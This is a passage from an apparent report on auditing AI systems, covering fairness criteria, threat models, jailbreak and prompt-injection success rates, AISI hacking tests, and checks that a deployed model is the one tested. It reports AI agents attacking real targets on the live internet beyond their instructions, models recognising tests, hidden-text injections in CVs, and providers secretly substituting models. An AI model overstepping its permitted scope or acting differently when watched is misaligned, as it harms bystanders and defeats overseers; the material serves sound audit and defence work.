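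That conclusion depends on the denominator. The 72.8% is a share of Claude's failures, and Claude failed less often than the others. About 10% of all Claude's headlines both left the claim uncorrected and mentioned ethnicity (0.138 × 0.728). For Llama, the share was at least about 13% (0.248 × 0.519), since even GPT-4o, which had the lowest rate, mentioned ethnicity in 51.9% of its failures. A Haitian reader would have seen more of these headlines from Llama than from Claude. An auditor whose only indicator was the share of uncorrected headlines that mentioned ethnicity would have ranked the two models in the wrong order for that reader.

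Small differences between models may also come from the labelling, because the keyword labels matched the human ones only 78.6% of the time. One published example of "no correction" is a headline about the mayor of Findlay, another Ohio city, managing a growing Haitian population. The headline mentions a controversy in Springfield but doesn't repeat the claim about pets, and it is debatable whether it harmed anyone's access to information.

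The ratings also involve a lot of judgement. Raman and colleagues rated the likelihood of harm to freedom of thought as high, giving weight to the extra mentions of ethnicity, although the models rarely changed a headline's slant. Another team could choose "low" from the same numbers. Raman and colleagues set no threshold, and they present the method as a way to support judgements rather than a definitive classification of harm. They also say the measures would need substantial changes for health care or law. The trial shows that the first four steps are feasible but leaves the fifth to anyone who uses the method in an audit.

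### HUDERIA and Article 27

Governments have also produced methods. The most detailed is the *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), the Council of Europe's guidance for assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU.

The method has four parts. Assessors first study the system's context and map who might suffer which harms. They then consult the people concerned, if they decide it is warranted. Next they rate each harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability. Finally they plan what to do about each harm. They should try first to avoid it, then to reduce it, and last to restore or compensate people afterwards.

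During the first part, assessors also ask "zero questions" about whether anyone should build or use the system at all. These include whether an existing method would solve the problem better, whether the data are good enough, and whether the effects would be fair across groups. For the hiring assistant, an employer with 40 applicants a year might conclude that a recruiter could read the CVs instead.

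HUDERIA is useful for a case like the career gaps because it separates the number of people harmed from a group's "exposure", the proportion of the group that is harmed. If 60 of 1,000 applicants have career gaps and the assistant marks down all of them, the number harmed is small but the group's exposure is 100%. The Council of Europe suggests that assessors allow for grave harms to a few people as well as mild harms to many. It also gives recruitment as an example of a function that can hurt vulnerable groups without threatening anyone's physical safety.

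HUDERIA is a limited source of audit criteria, though. It is not legally binding, it contains no fixed thresholds, and the Council of Europe states that the model's resources do not set minimum standards. Assessors may use numbers, words or both, and may skip parts. Two careful teams could follow it and disagree about the same system, so an employer would learn very little from a claim that a product "complies with HUDERIA".

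Article 27 of the EU's AI Act does create a legal duty. Before first using certain high-risk systems, the organisation that deploys them must assess the effect on fundamental rights. The text reproduced in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* lists six things the assessment must contain:

- the process in which the organisation will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
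- which people and groups the use is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how humans will oversee the system
- what the organisation will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

The organisation must notify the market surveillance authority of the results and update the assessment when something in it changes.

The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain uses in credit and insurance. An EU city council that ranked applicants with the hiring assistant would have to do the assessment, but an ordinary private employer would not. The rules for this class of system take effect on 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

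An auditor could check fairly easily whether an Article 27 assessment exists, covers all six points and is up to date. Those are reliable criteria, but an organisation could meet them with a system that treats people badly, because the article sets no level of risk above which the organisation must stop. The assessments may also be poor, since the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) found that many people who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess risks to rights systematically. An assessment's content is more useful to an auditor than these checks, because a good assessment names the groups and harms that the criteria should cover.

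### The same applicants, opposite verdicts

Two reasonable criteria can give opposite results even when everyone agrees on which right applies. Suppose the vendor also sells the hiring assistant to an American employer, which tests it on two groups of 100 applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 60 | 40 |
| Selected | 50 | 35 |
| Selected and qualified | 48 | 32 |
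| Selected but not qualified | 2 | 3 |
| Selection rate | 50/100 = 0.50 | 35/100 = 0.35 |
| True positive rate (qualified people selected) | 48/60 = 0.80 | 32/40 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate (unqualified people selected) | 2/40 = 0.05 | 3/60 = 0.05 |

The first auditor uses the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under it, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest rate for any group. Here the ratio is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70, so the assistant fails.

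The second auditor requires the assistant to make errors at the same rate in both groups. The assistant meets this standard exactly, because a qualified applicant has an 80% chance of selection in either group and an unqualified one has a 5% chance.

Neither auditor has made a mistake. If *q* is the proportion of a group that is qualified, the selection rate is

0.80*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*) = 0.05 + 0.75*q*

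which gives 0.50 when *q* is 0.6 and 0.35 when *q* is 0.4. The whole difference in selection comes from the difference in how many people count as qualified. To satisfy the four-fifths rule without changing anything for Group A, the assistant would have to select five more people from Group B. If all five were qualified, the true positive rate for Group B would rise to 37/40, or 0.93. If none were, its false positive rate would rise to 8/60, or 0.13. Either way, the assistant would now fail the second auditor's test.

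A third auditor might calculate what share of the people selected were qualified, which is 96% for Group A and 91% for Group B. Neither of the other tests detects this modest gap.

Which criterion is right depends largely on whether the employer's definition of "qualified" is sound. Equal error rates are reassuring only if it is. If the employer counts people as qualified when past recruiters would have hired them, or demands five years of unbroken experience for a job that doesn't need it, the difference between 60 and 40 may result from discrimination. The four-fifths rule ignores the "qualified" label, so it can flag this problem, but it can also flag an employer whose label is fair. US law treats failing the rule as a warning, not proof of discrimination, and the employer can still defend the selection method as related to the job.

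The parties have to name a specific measure of fairness before testing. They can name two, as long as they decide in advance what happens if the measures give conflicting results.

### When the objective is wrong

American hospitals used a commercial algorithm to find patients who needed extra care, but it was built around a bad label that harmed Black patients. It predicted how much each patient would cost in the future. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in *Science* that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score, because the health system had historically spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses. A measure closer to medical need would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those selected for extra support from 17.7% to 46.5%.

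In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) use the case to argue that the algorithm was "competently predicting the wrong thing". An auditor who judged it by the accuracy of its cost forecasts could have passed it. They call the danger "bias laundering", which can happen without the auditors intending it. An institution makes a political choice about what to predict and turns it into a technical target. Auditors then measure performance against that target, and the institution presents the result to the public with the authority of an audit.

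Their remedy is a "power test" of four questions. For the hiring assistant, an auditor might apply them as follows:

- **Who defined the problem?** The auditor records who decided that the assistant should predict, say, which applicants will stay two years, what alternatives they considered, and why staying two years is a good stand-in for being a good employee. People who leave early because of bad treatment would make it a poor one.
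- **Who controls the system?** The auditor checks whether the employer can obtain change logs and independent tests from the vendor, and whether it could switch to another product without losing its data.
- **Who benefits, and who bears the errors?** The employer may save 200 hours of reading while rejected applicants spend their own time on appeals. Ragnedda and Ruiu would count that time as part of the system's performance.
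- **Who can contest the result?** The auditor tests whether an applicant can see and correct the data, reach a person with authority to change the decision, and get an answer before someone else has the job.

Much of this would make good audit criteria. An auditor can submit a test appeal and time the response, or check whether a contract guarantees access to the logs. The first question is harder to audit. An auditor can confirm that the employer named its stand-in measure and gave reasons, but judging whether those reasons are good enough is partly a political matter, which accountants and engineers have no special authority to settle. Ragnedda and Ruiu want affected communities to influence the objective before anyone deploys the system, and they point out that the AI Act only encourages such participation "where appropriate". They have not reported a trial of the power test, so nobody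 knows yet whether it would catch more cases like the health algorithm.

Ragnedda and Ruiu's proposal still fills a gap. The six items in Article 27 describe how an organisation will use a system it has already chosen, and none requires it to justify the objective. HUDERIA's zero questions come closer, since assessors ask whether AI suits the problem, but they are voluntary. Ragnedda and Ruiu would add the test to existing impact assessments and procurement reviews rather than create a new agency, which seems sensible. A reviewer who had asked why the health algorithm used cost as a measure of need could have found its flaw before any testing began.

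### Are rights too vague to score?

Some people doubt that rights belong in an audit. Courts and philosophers have argued for decades about what equality or freedom of thought requires, and the IAASB says that vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that relying on numbers can exclude harms that are hard to count, such as the slow erosion of a culture, and that managers looking for a simple answer may treat a few indicators as the whole right. They also acknowledge that a company may adopt the method for publicity and change nothing.

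Accountants have a partial answer, because they already audit compliance with vague laws. ICAEW suggests that a law is too vague to use alone if two materially different accounts of the same facts could both count as properly prepared under it. Management must then write a "basis of preparation" explaining how it has applied the law to its organisation and why, and the auditor's opinion refers to both the law and this document. "Treat applicants fairly" is too vague by this test, as the example of Groups A and B shows. If management defines fair treatment as equal true and false positive rates and explains why, the auditor can check those rates and critics can challenge the definition.

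Management writes the basis of preparation, so a vendor will be tempted to choose an interpretation it already meets. In the EU's platform audits the problem was reversed, because audit firms had to invent their own criteria. Involving the employer and applicants helps, and so does publishing the basis of preparation before the tests.

A criterion can be a requirement rather than a score. For example, "A named recruiter reviews every application that the assistant ranks below the first page" is precise, and an auditor can verify it from records and interviews. Some aspects of a right, such as dignity, may be impossible to capture even in this kind of criterion. The auditor should then list them as outside the audit's conclusion rather than invent a number.

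People will still disagree about what a right requires, but leaving rights out of the audit would not prevent that kind of disagreement. An auditor who measures only accuracy has accepted somebody's view of what counts as a correct answer, and the health algorithm is an example of what can follow. Rights at least have a public text and a body of law behind them, which people who dislike the chosen criterion can use to argue against it.

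### Rights or catastrophic risk

People also disagree about which harms should come first. Much of the discussion of the leading AI companies concerns catastrophes, such as an AI system that escapes human control or helps someone build a weapon. Domino and Weedon (2026) object in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that this focus draws attention away from AI's current effects on people and their rights. In their view, companies and experts present risk as an objective property of a model, even though people with their own interests chose which risks to name and measure. They argue that responsibility then falls to the companies and technical evaluators, and that accountability and compensation get less attention. They note that the METR and Redwood investigation left governance out of its scope, although its report described several human design decisions that contributed to the attack on Hugging Face.

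Safety researchers often begin with a dangerous capability in a model and work out how it could lead to harm. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, argues that policymakers should begin with the harm and work back to everything that contributes to it. The essay compares the usual approach to the response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, in which nearly 1,400 people died. The authorities built a $14.5 billion flood-control system because the levees had failed, but weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. Similarly, a company that filters a chatbot's answers for forbidden content may miss harm that develops over a very long conversation, as the model's safety training becomes less effective.

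Those who focus on models reply that, by acting during training or before release, a developer can reduce the risk from many later uses at once, especially deliberate misuse. The attack on Hugging Face supports this view, since an auditor who started from the rights of OpenAI's customers would have had no reason to look at the unreleased model behind most of the attack.

The severity factors in the UN Guiding Principles don't favour either side. A catastrophe would be extreme in scale and scope, impossible to remedy, and a violation of the right to life, so a baseline built on rights can include it. The main difference is in the available evidence. An employer's records show how often the hiring assistant rejects people with career gaps, but there is no record of how often AI causes a catastrophe, so auditors measure capabilities instead and rely on assumptions about how a capability would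 lead to harm. This makes the criteria for catastrophic harm weaker, but that is a poor reason to drop them when the potential harm is so large.

The scope of the audit should therefore decide the baseline. Testing the hiring assistant for help with biological weapons would waste money, but an audit of a company that trains the most capable models would be incomplete without such tests. That company's products also affect people's jobs, privacy and access to information, so its auditors need both baselines. They should report the results separately, because a good result on weapons is no evidence about discrimination.

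## Threat model: who or what could cause harm, and how

A hiring assistant that ranks honest CVs well may still be misled by hidden instructions or by a database that a dishonest recruiter has edited. The auditor has to decide who or what might cause harm before choosing the tests, and a threat model is the written record of that decision.

A usable threat model has six fields. The auditor records what needs protecting, who or what threatens it, and the threat's skill, access and budget. The auditor then describes how the threat could use these to cause harm, lists the safeguards that should be working, and states what the threat model excludes.

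Attackers have different degrees of access to a model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who can inspect a model's internals, those who see its outputs with probabilities attached, and those who see only the finished text. An applicant usually sees even less, only whether they are invited to an interview.

The safeguards need their own field because they can change the result severalfold. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8 as a coding assistant, an attacker who adapted to the model succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them. An auditor who assumed the safeguards were on would understate the risk more than threefold for a customer who had switched them off.

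People often confuse a threat model with other documents. For applicants who try to manipulate the ranking, the entries might read:

- Hazard list: "Applicants may manipulate the ranking."
- Risk register: "Manipulated ranking. Likelihood medium, severity medium. Owner: head of recruitment. Next review: June."
- Scope statement: "Release 4.2, as the employer has run it since 2 March 2026."
- Threat model: "An applicant with no technical skill copies hidden text from a web forum into a CV and submits up to 100 versions under different names. The vendor's filter should remove the text."

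Only the threat model is detailed enough to design a test from. With it, the auditor knows to collect tricks from forums, submit each one many times and leave the filter on.

### Attacks, the system's own behaviour and ordinary failure

Harm can come from people who misuse or attack a system, from the system's own behaviour, or from an ordinary failure with no adversary. The table gives a threat model for each, using the hiring example.

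| Field | Attack | The assistant's own behaviour | Ordinary failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs protecting | Honest applicants' chance of reaching the first page | Applicants' privacy | Applicants' chance to apply in time |
| Who or what threatens it | An applicant who wants a better rank | The assistant, doing its task by a means nobody approved | An out-of-date database |
| Skill, access and budget | Can copy a trick from a forum; sees only the employer's reply; 100 attempts | Can read every CV and search the web; handles thousands of CVs a month | No skill or intent; about 4,000 questions a month |
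| Route to harm | Hidden text in the CV tells the model to rank it first | The assistant looks up applicants' social media to fill gaps in their CVs | The employer extends a deadline, the chat still gives the old one, and applicants give up |
| Safeguards assumed to work | A filter removes invisible text | Instructions forbid such searches, and a log records every search | Recruiters update the database along with the advertisement |
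| Excluded | Break-ins at the vendor | Actions by the interview calendar | Questions in languages other than English |

Each column needs its own test. Attackers look for any trick that works, and a random sample of CVs would rarely contain one. Testers therefore have to try to break the assistant within the attacker's budget and report the most successful attack they find.

A random sample is the right way to measure ordinary failure. If the auditor draws 1,000 real questions about deadlines and the assistant gets 20 wrong, it will probably get a similar number wrong for the next 1,000 applicants. But those questions provide almost no evidence about how the assistant would handle attackers, since nobody who asked them was trying to cause an error.

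To test the assistant's own behaviour, the auditor gives it long, realistic tasks and the means to overstep its limits, then checks its actions as well as its answers. Rare behaviour only shows up over many runs, and some models can recognise a test.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found by accident that AI agents can themselves be a source of harm. On 28 July 2026 it gave agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of the 122 runs, which used seven models, an agent acted without permission on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. The testers had asked the agents to attack only the simulation, so a threat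 model that covered only malicious humans would have missed the problem.

Some developers already report the three sources separately. Anthropic's assessment of Sonnet 5 gives results for resistance to misuse, for risky behaviour that the model starts by itself, and for hallucination, which is an ordinary failure. It also found that, in cyber-related coding tests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones. A developer can thus reduce one source of harm while increasing another, and a combined score could hide the increase.

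### The same success rate against different attackers

Suppose the auditor finds that hidden text lifts a CV to the top of the ranking in 0.5% of attempts. If *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

With *p* = 0.005, the chance of getting at least one CV through is 0.5% for an applicant who sends one, 39% for someone who sends 100, and 99% for someone with a script that sends 1,000. The auditor can't call a 0.5% success rate per attempt safe or unsafe without saying which of these people the employer has to worry about. The employer may also face 1,000 applicants who each try once, in which case about five will get through.

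Attempts are independent if the result of one tells you nothing about the next. This often fails because some tricks are better than others. *The Great Pretender*, a paper on jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its own rules), uses a weaker assumption. *The Great Pretender* (2026) gives each harmful request its own success rate and treats repeated attempts as independent only once that rate is fixed. The average chance of at least one success is then

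1 − E[(1 − *p*)ᴺ]

where E is the average over all requests. This is never higher than the figure from the simple formula with the average *p*, and it can be far lower.

For example, suppose one trick in 20 works 10% of the time and the other 19 never work. The average success rate is still 0.5%. An applicant who picks a trick at random and repeats it 100 times has about a 5% chance of success, because 19 of the 20 tricks are useless. An applicant who picks a new trick at random for each attempt again has a 39% chance. The threat model therefore has to cover how attackers use their attempts as well as how many they have.

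Real measurements show the same flattening. The security firm Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 against strong prompt injections, instructions hidden in material that a model reads, like the white text in a CV. The middle column gives the results reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the last column gives what the simple formula predicts from the first result.

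| Attempts | Measured success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula is roughly right for ten attempts but much too pessimistic for 100. Even so, 63% is more than 13 times the single-attempt rate of 4.7%, and an auditor who reported only that rate would badly mislead a customer who faces persistent attackers.

Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. An applicant who notices which version of a CV led to an interview can improve the next one, and a trick that works will spread to other applicants. The employer can also learn from earlier attempts. If it blocks an account after three suspicious CVs, the other 97 attempts cannot succeed.

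Repetition helps some attacks more than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes how an attack that looks weaker on one attempt can overtake a stronger one after many. The safest course is to measure the success rate at the number of attempts in the threat model. If that costs too much, the auditor can estimate the success rate from fewer attempts per request, but should state the assumptions behind the estimate.

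### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Many developers test a defence with a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these, the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used a lot of computing power, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two of the defences, the rate rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to above 95%. They also held a competition with over 500 human participants, who succeeded in every scenario.

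The researchers assumed an attacker with plentiful computing power, as is standard in security research, because they wanted to know whether the defences worked at all, not how much it cost to break them. An employer may care more about the cost. Few applicants would rent a cluster of processors to get a job in a shop, so a defence that a well-funded laboratory can break might still be good enough until somebody publishes a cheap version of the attack.

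The gap persists in newer models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tried 7,826 harmful requests on Anthropic's models and counted an attempt as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed the answer was harmful.

| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% |

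These percentages exaggerate the gap somewhat. Franco tried each request with six fixed templates and counted each template as a separate attempt, but counted each adaptive search as one attempt however many prompts it used. The fixed templates succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8, so they worked for at most 80 of the 7,826 requests, or about 1%. Adaptive search's success rate per request was therefore at least eight times as high, compared with the 50 times implied by the table.

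Most of the adaptive successes came within the first one or two refinements and later ones added little, so an attacker with a small budget could have achieved much of the same result. Fable 5.1, a newer model, did worse than Fable 5, at 8.75%. Franco used a different AI attacker against it, however, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that fixed attacks rarely beat. The researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on 40 cases from a "vulnerable subset", so some of the increase may come from choosing cases that were harder to defend.

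Some defences have withstood adaptive attackers in tests. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups by an AI attacker that learned from its failures. The attacker eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself, but a filter in ordinary software, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Models have also improved. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in Anthropic's tests of Opus 5, attacks on the model as a browser assistant succeeded in none of 129 scenarios.

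A test in which no attack succeeds is good evidence about attackers like the ones in the test, but weaker evidence about better ones, as Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, pointed out after 6,000 attempts on another system had failed. He still advised against using such systems where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

### A hardened network with nobody on guard

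On 1 December 2026, AISI published the results of its hardest hacking test so far. The test network, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's earlier test networks had weaknesses planted for the models to find, but Zero Energy had no planted weaknesses. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

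The models started on a computer that could reach the network but had no passwords for it. Their goal was to take control of the research division's Windows systems. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

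Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the conditions behind these results, most of which helped the attacker:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse for hacking.
- The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI system responded to alerts.
- Some Windows protections were off for technical reasons, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
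- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the network's edge.

Unlike most company networks, the network was also small and had no real users or cloud services. But AISI noted that better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could have improved the models' performance.

The result is strong evidence that these models can move through a well-configured network on their own when nobody is trying to stop them. It doesn't show that they would succeed against a company whose staff watch for intruders, because a typical run lasted 15 hours and the test could not show whether staff would have noticed in that time. The router mistake also let the models skip a stage of the attack that they might not have completed.

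Having defenders does not guarantee that an attack will fail either. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had its own experts attack two organisations at the same time using the same methods. Staff at one pulled the affected machines off the network within 2 to 20 minutes and nobody at the other responded, but the experts took over the entire Windows domain at both. They were experienced humans who could change their approach after being caught, and Zero Energy did not test whether the models can do the same.

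Switching off the safeguards was the right choice for testing what the models can do, which is what OpenAI's "Critical" rating for hacking ability depends on. Under its safety framework, OpenAI gives a model this rating if, among other things, the model can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. AISI said its results supported the rating for both models. Measuring what members of the public can do with the released product would require a test with the safeguards on. OpenAI reports, for instance, that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

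### How AI developers document threats

The leading developers publish safety frameworks that state which dangers they test for and what they will do about them. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) compares the versions in force in June 2026.

| Framework | Dangers it covers | How it connects them to decisions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself | A "High" rating requires safeguards before release; a "Critical" rating requires them during development too |
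| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.3 | Catastrophic risks | Risk reports set out threats, abilities, safeguards and the remaining risk |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Misuse, automated AI research, models that act against their developers' intentions | Capability levels trigger assessments of risk before and after safeguards |

All three concentrate on extreme harm, from both human misuse and the systems' own behaviour. They therefore leave out smaller harms, such as an applicant missing a deadline because of a wrong answer.

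Samadi suggests scoring such documents out of 100, with 12 points for the threat model. A good threat model identifies the actor, the capability, the route to harm, the scale of the harm and the uncertainty. A poor one refers to "misuse" in general without giving a route. The score measures how well the document supports its claims, not whether the model is safe, because a careful document may rest on evidence that outsiders can't see.

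A developer may have good reason to withhold part of a threat model, because publishing a detailed route to a biological weapon would be dangerous. Samadi gives partial credit if the developer explains what it has withheld and why. An auditor would still need to read the full version in confidence.

OpenAI's definition of "Critical" does not cover all six fields above. It specifies the capability, the target and the amount of human help, but not the attacker's budget or the safeguards. That is reasonable for a threshold that describes a model's abilities, but too little for an audit of the released product, where attackers differ and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk. An auditor should therefore also attack from an account that looks harmless, since a competent criminal would try to get one.

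The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, calls for more explicit threat models. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to write scenarios for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They also agree to state which attackers their security must keep out, including insiders. But the developers still write the scenarios themselves.

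### Unforeseen harms and convenient attackers

A written threat model contains only the threats that somebody thought of. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing passwords or keys that someone had left exposed. Even specialists in security testing can overlook such routes, so an auditor of hiring software can too.

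The best reply is to run open-ended tests alongside the scored ones. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body whose members develop advanced AI, distinguishes reviews that confirm a developer's work from tests in which outsiders choose their own methods. If recruiters and applicants find a serious problem while freely exploring the hiring assistant, the auditor can add it to the threat model and test for it properly. The EU code also asks its signatories for open-ended testing, though such testing cannot prove that every problem has been found.

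The other objection is that the auditee can assume a conveniently weak attacker. The vendor could write that applicants have no technical skill and send one CV each. Hidden text would then give each applicant a 0.5% chance of success, which sounds acceptable. If each applicant sent 100 CVs, that chance could be as high as 39%. The vendor could report the lower figure without falsifying anything, although an auditee can also supply misleading evidence.

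Outside reviewers can catch this if they see the threat model before testing. The Frontier Model Forum describes reviewers who notice that a test assumes all users have the same skill level, or that a hacking exercise measures puzzle-solving rather than real attacks. A reviewer of the hiring assistant could check the employer's records for people who applied many times under different names. But the Forum lets developers decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders, and says few organisations can do the work. Reviewers also miss mistakes, as with the router mistake in Zero Energy, which had help from SpecterOps and the NCSC.

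A threat model also needs revising as attackers change. In November 2026, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, but cheap, capable open models had cut their costs and made them faster and more persistent. A threat model from the spring might list the right attack routes but assume far too small a budget for the attackers.

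Incidents are another reason to revise a threat model. On 1 October, about two months after its agents had acted on the live internet, AISI published changes to the security of its tests and said that work remained. It had also introduced a test for unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain, meaning attacks through software that other programs depend on. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out these attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

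If a new trick against the hiring assistant appears on a forum, or repeat applications suddenly rise, the auditor should update the attacker's assumed skill or budget and rerun the affected tests. If the vendor asks the auditor to assume a weaker attacker after a bad result, the auditor should report results for both and require evidence, such as application records, that the weaker one is realistic.

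## Verification: whether the evidence describes the real system

An auditor can settle the scope, the criteria and the threat model and still gather evidence about the wrong system. Suppose the hiring assistant passes every test on the vendor's test server. Before relying on the result, the employer needs answers to four questions:

1. Is the model that the auditor tested the one that ranks real applicants?
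2. Are the outputs and logs authentic and complete?
3. Did the vendor tune the assistant, or its answers, to the audit?
4. Did the model behave differently because it recognised a test?

The verification regime is the set of arrangements for answering these questions. It has to guard against honest mistakes as well as fraud. A vendor may update the live system during the audit and forget to tell anyone, and a model may recognise a test without anyone at the vendor intending it to.

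### Is the tested model the deployed one?

Most businesses use a language model through an API, an interface that receives text over the internet and sends text back. The customer can't see which model wrote the reply. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains that a provider can save money by answering with a smaller model or with a "quantized" copy, whose numbers are rounded to use less memory. It might also switch models for an innocent reason, such as heavy traffic.

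Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found signs that some "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, substitute other models. They identified 17 such services used in the research for 187 academic papers, and tested eight models through three of them. Eleven of the 24 combinations failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's replies to chosen questions with those of known models. Two services that sold GPT-5 returned replies resembling those of a small open model, GLM-4-9B. Other failures were milder; for example, some replies resembled those of a neighbouring version of the right model. Since all three services were unofficial resellers, the result is weak evidence about established providers.

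Cai and colleagues tried the main ways for an outsider to check which model is answering.

| Check | What the auditor does | Its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Asks the model who made it | A hidden instruction can change the answer, and models rarely know their own size or precision |
| Writing style | Trains a classifier on text from known models | It does well on different models, but does no better than guessing on quantized copies |
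| Distribution of replies | Tests statistically whether two sets of replies could come from the same model | With a fifth of the replies from a quantized copy, it did no better than chance |
| Benchmark | Compares the score with the published one | Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on one benchmark and its quantized copy 77.8% |
| Word probabilities | Compares the probabilities behind each word with those of a trusted copy | The auditor needs such a copy and the provider's cooperation, and different hardware causes small differences |

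If a check uses familiar questions, a provider can also beat it by recognising them and sending only those to the genuine model. One defence is to use questions that look like ordinary traffic. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test of this kind that needs only one reply per question.

A provider that substitutes a cheaper model on a small share of requests is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes this as the case that matters economically, since the provider saves money while most replies stay genuine. It also warns that an honest provider may use a different randomness setting or add its own standing instructions, which an auditor could mistake for a different model.

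Zhang and colleagues set up services whose true models they knew, and the fingerprint test missed 5% of the substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest cases. If an auditor used it to screen 1,000 providers, 10 of which cheat, it would flag nine or ten of the cheats and about 30 honest providers. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate further rather than proof of cheating.

A model that passes the fingerprint test can still perform differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three resellers, yet its accuracy on a set of medical questions was about 37% through them, against 84% through Google's own service. An auditor of the hiring assistant should therefore check the model's identity and also compare the test server's rankings with the live system's.

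### What attestation proves

Hardware can provide stronger evidence than the model's replies. Some recent processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that the operator can't secretly alter. When the vendor loads the assistant into it, the processor calculates a hash, a short code that changes if the software or the model changes. The processor then signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. The auditor compares the signed hash with the one recorded during testing. If they match, the same files are running, and the auditor can confirm this without seeing the model's internals.

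In a trial by Cai and colleagues with a small model on one processor, this protection reduced total output by less than 3% when 64 requests ran at once, and by about 15% for a single request. They consider it the most robust defense against substitution, but providers have to adopt it, and customers have to trust the processor's manufacturer instead of the provider.

Cryptographers offer two other tools. With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider commits to a particular model and then proves that this model computed a given answer, without revealing the model. In a tamper-evident log, each entry stores a hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. The operator must also regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, or it could rewrite the whole chain undetected.

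| Tool | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | A genuine processor loaded files that match a known hash | Whether every request goes to that processor, and whether the hash covers the standing instructions and filters |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model computed this answer | Whether it is the model the auditor tested; the method is also still very slow for large models |
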